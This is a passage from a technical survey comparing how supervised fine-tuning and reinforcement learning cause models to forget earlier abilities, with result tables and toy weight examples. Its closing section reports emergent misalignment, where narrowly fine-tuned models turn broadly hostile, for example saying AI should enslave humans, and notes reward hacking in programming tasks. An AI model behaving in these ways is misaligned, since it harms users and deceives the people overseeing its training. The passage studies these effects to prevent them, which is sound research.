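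The digit problem also allowed a test of whether reinforcement learning has any advantage beyond its small KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT with "oracle" labels, drawn from the perfectly accurate distribution nearest to the starting network. These labels keep the network's own proportions among the correct digits, whereas one of the ordinary SFT datasets labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. (The appendix defines the oracle by forward KL, which is infinite for any perfectly accurate policy if the starting network ever errs. Rescaling the probabilities of the correct digits, as in the lemma on rejection sampling, is the natural reading.)

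The oracle result is good evidence that the target distribution matters more than the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning. It doesn't explain why a larger change on digits makes the model worse at classifying clothing, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic explanation for this.

### Which part of reinforcement learning protects old abilities

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and reinforcement learning on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. All rewards came from automatic checks. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each cell below gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

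| New task | SFT on a larger model's answers | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

REINFORCE is a simple policy-gradient method that uses the raw reward and doesn't compare responses with one another. Chen and colleagues included it to test the explanation of Song Lai and coauthors (2025), who attribute low forgetting to the form of the update rather than to on-policy data. REINFORCE also forgot little, so GRPO's way of scoring responses can't be essential to low forgetting. The clearest evidence is from MMLU, where REINFORCE gained nearly as much as SFT with no loss elsewhere. On Countdown, it learned so little that low forgetting is unsurprising.

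An explicit KL penalty made little difference either, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main protection against forgetting.

They also tested SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, which was missing from the earlier comparison of four objectives. In theory, this training should move the model toward the nearest successful policy, yet it caused much more forgetting than GRPO. The next table shows the forward KL on the new task, followed by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

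| Model and new task | SFT on its own answers | SFT on a larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4, 6.9 | 61.1, 26.2 | 2.6, 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3, 34.6 | 48.4, 28.9 | 4.1, 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7, 25.3 | 1254.7, 24.2 | 70.6, −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0, 3.0 | 47.8, 6.2 | 1.5, 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0, 14.0 | 9.2, 11.9 | 0.4, 0.5 |
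| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1, 19.5 | 846.6, 29.5 | 34.9, 0.9 |

SFT on the model's own answers didn't reach the nearest policy. Raising a success rate from 50% to 90% by reweighting existing answers takes a forward KL of only 0.5 nats, and most of the values in the first column are far larger. The model probably learned the particular texts it was trained on, because five samples per prompt represent a distribution over long texts very poorly. A learning rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task.

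Sampling new answers at the start of each epoch largely solved the problem. This version of SFT was at least as accurate as ordinary SFT on the new task, with little or no forgetting. So refreshing the data matters in practice, even though the three-answer calculation showed that filtering once can be better in an ideal case.

These figures support only part of the forgetting law. GRPO has the smallest KL and the smallest loss in every row, but in four of the six rows, the version of SFT with the larger KL forgot less. Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. The Llama model had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while the Qwen model had a KL of 3.0 after SFT on its own MMLU answers and lost 14 points. Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.52 over all the models, methods and tasks.

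On-policy data alone isn't enough to preserve earlier abilities either. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, comparing GRPO with self-distillation, which also learns from the model's own responses. After the mathematics stage, self-distillation with a fixed teacher scored 56.4% in mathematics, and GRPO scored 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, self-distillation's mathematics score had dropped to 34.4% and its tool-use score to 9.9%. A version with a rapidly updated teacher fell to nearly zero after the third stage. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

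The theorem on excess KL concerns only how far self-distillation moves the model. The step from that distance to forgetting relies on the forgetting law.

### Why KL on the new task can mislead

An example with two weights, u and v, shows why KL on the new task can't guarantee retention. Suppose both weights start at zero. The log-odds of a correct answer are u + v on the new task and 2 + 3(u − v) on the old one. Three different updates have exactly the same effect on the new task:

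| Weights (u, v) | Correct on the new task | Forward KL on the new task | Correct on the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), start | 50% | 0 | 88% |
| (1, 1) | 88% | 0.43 | 88% |
| (2, 0) | 88% | 0.43 | 99.97% |
| (0, 2) | 88% | 0.43 | 2% |

Gradient descent on the new task moves the parameters along (1, 1). This does not change performance on the old task here, but only because the old task depends on a perpendicular direction. If the old task depended on u + v instead, every update that helped the new task would also affect the old one.

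The example also suggests why the law holds within one experiment. Runs on the same data from the same starting model may move the weights in similar directions. For small changes, both KL divergences then grow with the square of the distance moved, so each predicts the other. The ratio between them depends on the pair of tasks, which may be why Chen and colleagues found poor agreement across tasks.

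A reliable bound must use prompts from the old task. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that the fall in average reward on an old task is at most

B √(H D/2),

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum response length in tokens, and D is the average forward KL per token on the old task. The responses used to measure D come from the old policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total KL, HD, of 0.02, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Once HD reaches 2, the bound is 100 points and guarantees nothing. A large KL on the old task may also be harmless, for instance if the model only rewords its correct answers.

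Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had underestimated forgetting. Song Lai and coauthors had used datasets two to seven years older than their model. The model's pre-training data might have included similar material, making it easy to retain. Luo and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which handles images and text, on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts.

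| Method | Average accuracy right after training on each task | Average accuracy after all five |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO, another policy-gradient method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, their method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

GRPO lost 11 points and SFT lost 22, which supports the claim that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. But GRPO's 11-point loss contradicts the stronger claim that reinforcement learning resists forgetting on its own. General abilities also declined, with the average of eleven other benchmark scores falling from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 50.9% with GSPO.

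The KL penalty in the table uses prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues conclude that such a penalty doesn't reliably improve retention, because its benefit wasn't consistent across the three model sizes they tested. But in this 4-billion-parameter model, it raised final accuracy by nearly four points and lowered immediate accuracy by less than one point.

CPO penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. When the researchers instead protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, immediate accuracy was almost the same (69.2%) but final accuracy was only 56.2%. Two models can learn the new tasks about equally well but forget very different amounts, as in the two-weight example.

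The theory behind CPO only partly explains its success. The penalty derived from it applies to the squared change in each weight, but that version reached just 57.4%. The large gain came from penalising the absolute change, which keeps most of the protected weights almost fixed.

### What the mixture model proves

Theorists often explain the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning by the direction of the KL divergence each minimises. SFT minimises the forward KL from the data to the policy, while KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL from the policy to the closed-form optimum. Researchers usually expect a policy trained with forward KL to cover every kind of answer in its target and one trained with reverse KL to concentrate on a few, which would suggest that reinforcement learning forgets more.

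Chen and colleagues studied the contradiction in simulations with bell-shaped distributions, where one peak represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. When the policy had a single peak, forward KL did cause less forgetting. The policy lost 64% of its overlap with the old peak, compared with 70% under reverse KL. When the policy began with two peaks, reverse KL could move one to the new task and leave the old peak in place, while forward KL lost 12% of the overlap. Reverse KL also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already produced.

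Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned this picture into theorems. Let w be the probability that the policy gives to old behaviour. If old and new responses never overlap and SFT uses only new data, its loss is

log(1/(1 − w)) + a term that does not depend on w.

The loss is 1.39 at w = 0.75 and zero at w = 0, so training removes the old behaviour completely, even if the policy already models both kinds perfectly. For reverse KL, the target contains a share a of old behaviour, and the corresponding term is

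w log(w/a) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − a)),

which is smallest at w = a. The old behaviour therefore survives.

This contrast comes from the targets, not from the direction of the KL divergence. With non-overlapping responses, forward KL to the same mixed target is also smallest at w = a. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also show this by proving that SFT keeps a share λ of old behaviour if a share λ of its training data is old.

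In KL-penalised reinforcement learning, old behaviour is part of the target because the penalty is defined relative to the reference model. The theorem therefore supports explicit regularisation, but it can't explain why the GRPO models of Shenfeld and colleagues retained their abilities without a KL penalty.

The mixture also has no prompts. In a language model, old abilities usually concern prompts other than the new ones. If the model had separate weights for each prompt, it could lose its old behaviour on the new prompts without changing its behaviour on the rest. Forgetting across prompts therefore requires shared weights, which the mixture leaves out.

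A further theorem concerns damage to the old behaviour itself rather than changes in its share of responses. Under reverse KL, updates disturb an already correct old component only to the extent that old and new responses overlap, and the disturbance shrinks exponentially as they move apart. Small batches can still cause problems because they may contain no examples of the old behaviour. If that behaviour has a probability of 1%, it is missing from about half of all batches of 64 responses. Adding old examples with suitable weights corrects this without changing the objective.

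### Training a preference-tuned model again

Developers may also want to keep the results of preference training when they train a model further. Chen and colleagues tested this with AlpacaEval, on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before further training. It won 42.0% after training on Countdown with GRPO and 0.0% after training on the same task with SFT.

A model that scores zero may still have some conversational ability. After training on a single kind of puzzle, it might have learned to treat every request as a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored supposedly forgotten abilities. Whether training erased an ability or only changed when the model uses it matters for theory, although users see the same effect until someone restores the ability.

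In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained several models for safety with GRPO and then fine-tuned them on the GSM8K mathematics problems, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and whether they used LoRA. The safety and helpfulness rewards both fell as the KL divergence from the safety-trained model grew, and helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token, though larger models lost less.

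Their remedy acts during the earlier stage. It chooses the policy whose reward would remain highest under the worst change within a fixed KL divergence. This is equivalent to maximising

−λ log E[exp(−r/λ)]

in place of the average reward E[r], with a smaller λ giving more weight to bad responses. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 on 90% of responses and 0 on the rest, while another always earns 0.85. The first has the higher average, but with λ = 0.5 it scores only 0.75, so the method prefers the second. In a test on mathematics, models trained this way had 22% higher accuracy than GRPO models after further training on code.

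KL(Q || π) is infinite if a changed policy Q does anything that the original policy π never does, so a policy that always refuses unsafe requests counts as perfectly robust under the formula. But further training changes the weights and can make the policy comply with those requests. The method may still help, but its guarantee covers only changes that keep this KL divergence small on the original prompts.

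### Performance on unfamiliar prompts

Whether a model retains old abilities is a separate question from whether it can apply a new one in unfamiliar situations. Robert Kirk and coauthors studied the second question in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). In one experiment, they trained models to summarise forum posts and tested them on news articles. RLHF generalised better than SFT, especially when the test prompts differed more from the training prompts, but it also reduced diversity, as mentioned earlier.

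This is one of the few direct comparisons that used preference training. It doesn't isolate implicit regularisation, because RLHF also used preference data that SFT did not use. The better results on new prompts could come from that extra data, from on-policy training or from the KL penalty.

Shawn Im and Yixuan Li prove in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024) that if the training pairs fall into sufficiently distinct groups, a model trained with DPO ranks new pairs from the same groups correctly with high probability. They follow the margin of each training pair over a finite number of gradient steps instead of assuming that training reaches the minimum of the loss.

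Analysing a finite number of training steps is more realistic than analysing the maximum-margin limit, which real runs don't approach. But the guarantee is about ranking, and a policy can rank two responses correctly while both lose probability to a third. The guarantee also assumes that new pairs resemble the training pairs, so it doesn't cover the kind of shift that Kirk and coauthors tested.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Tianzhe Chu and coauthors, 2025) made a broader claim, based on a card game and a navigation task with automatically checked rewards. In the card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to reach 24, and the rule for valuing face cards changed between training and testing. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule, while SFT reduced it.

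Hangzhan Jin and coauthors (2025) later found that performance on the changed rules rose early in SFT and fell as SFT continued. Reinforcement learning then mostly restored the lost performance. Comparing reinforcement learning with the last SFT checkpoint can therefore exaggerate its advantage, and stopping SFT earlier would provide part of the same benefit.

Wang and colleagues trained a model in one domain and tested it in others. They found that the direction of transfer depends on the pair of tasks.

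| Training | GPQA science questions | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 81.6% |
| Mathematics, GRPO | 62.8% | 80.8% |
| Mathematics, self-distillation | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Tool use, GRPO | 62.3% | 77.4% |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 60.7% | 86.5% |

GRPO changed less after training on mathematics, but after training on tool use it lowered the score on logic puzzles, while self-distillation raised it. Self-distillation's largest losses were on tasks moderately different from the training data, while very similar and very different tasks mostly benefited. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tasks in between are similar enough for the update to affect them but not similar enough to benefit. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and GPQA accounts for many of the losses.

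### Emergent misalignment

A narrow dataset can also change a model's behaviour far outside its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and coauthors fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to some unrelated questions, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer-security class, so the code alone can't explain it.

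At least two solutions fit the training data. The model could learn to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, or it could become more willing to cause harm in general. Which solution it learns depends on the training procedure and on what it learned in pre-training.

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and coauthors argue in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) that the general solution is easier to reach. They worked with datasets such as bad medical advice. To obtain a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they added a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model on other topics. They then compared the narrow and general solutions in two main ways:

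- **Efficiency:** for a weight change of a given size, the general solution reached a lower loss on the training data.
- **Stability:** random changes to the weights raised the loss of the general solution less. When training continued without the KL penalty, the narrow solution also drifted back towards the general one.

An example with two weights shows how this can happen. The weight u represents a general tendency to cause harm, which pre-training has made easy to adjust, and v applies only to medicine. Suppose the log-odds of bad advice rise by 3u + v on medical prompts and by 3u on all others, and training must raise the log-odds on medical prompts by 4.

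| Solution | Weights (u, v) | Size of the change | Rise on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | (1.2, 0.4) | 1.26 | 3.6 |
| Narrow | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |

Gradient descent from zero reaches the solution nearest to zero, so 90% of the change carries over to other topics. An optimiser that moves both weights equally would reach (1, 1), where 75% carries over. The example also reproduces the drift. With the usual SFT loss, the gradient never reaches zero, so a model at (0, 4) keeps moving in the direction (3, 1) once the penalty is removed. When the medical log-odds have risen by another 2, those on other prompts have risen by 1.8.

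The solution closest to the original weights is therefore far from conservative in its behaviour. Measuring KL on medical prompts wouldn't reveal this, because the two solutions behave identically on those prompts.

The efficiency comparison is limited because the KL penalty adds a constraint to the narrow model's training, and a constraint can never lower the best achievable training loss. Some disadvantage was certain, so only its size is informative. The size of a weight change also depends on how the network represents its functions, since rescaling u and v in the example could make the narrow solution the smaller change. The drift after removing the penalty is stronger evidence because it shows where ordinary training goes.

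### What carries over to preference training

The experiments on bad advice and insecure code used SFT. Offline preference training could produce the same effect if the dataset consistently preferred harmful answers, or answers with some subtler fault. In the linearised account of DPO, the gradient components that two responses share cancel. If both responses answer the same medical question, the remaining gradient mostly reflects the difference between good and bad advice. The linear model therefore suggests that DPO might learn the general tendency even more readily than SFT, though this is a prediction, not an experimental result.

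On-policy training has a partial safeguard, because it can only reinforce responses that the model already produces. A well-behaved model rarely gives deliberately bad advice, so a faulty reward would seldom reinforce it. The safeguard is weaker for mistakes that the model makes often. OpenAI researchers reported emergent misalignment in 2025 after using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for incorrect answers. Anthropic researchers also found broader misalignment in experiments on reward hacking in programming tasks. Both studies used automatic scoring instead of human preferences.

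The usual KL penalty in RLHF protects behaviour only on the prompts used to compute it. If those prompts cover many subjects, the penalty works much like the one that kept bad medical advice narrow, but if they all concern one subject, it barely discourages the general solution. A developer who trains on narrow preference data can add unrelated prompts to the penalty without collecting new labels, since computing the KL divergence requires only probabilities from the trained and reference models.
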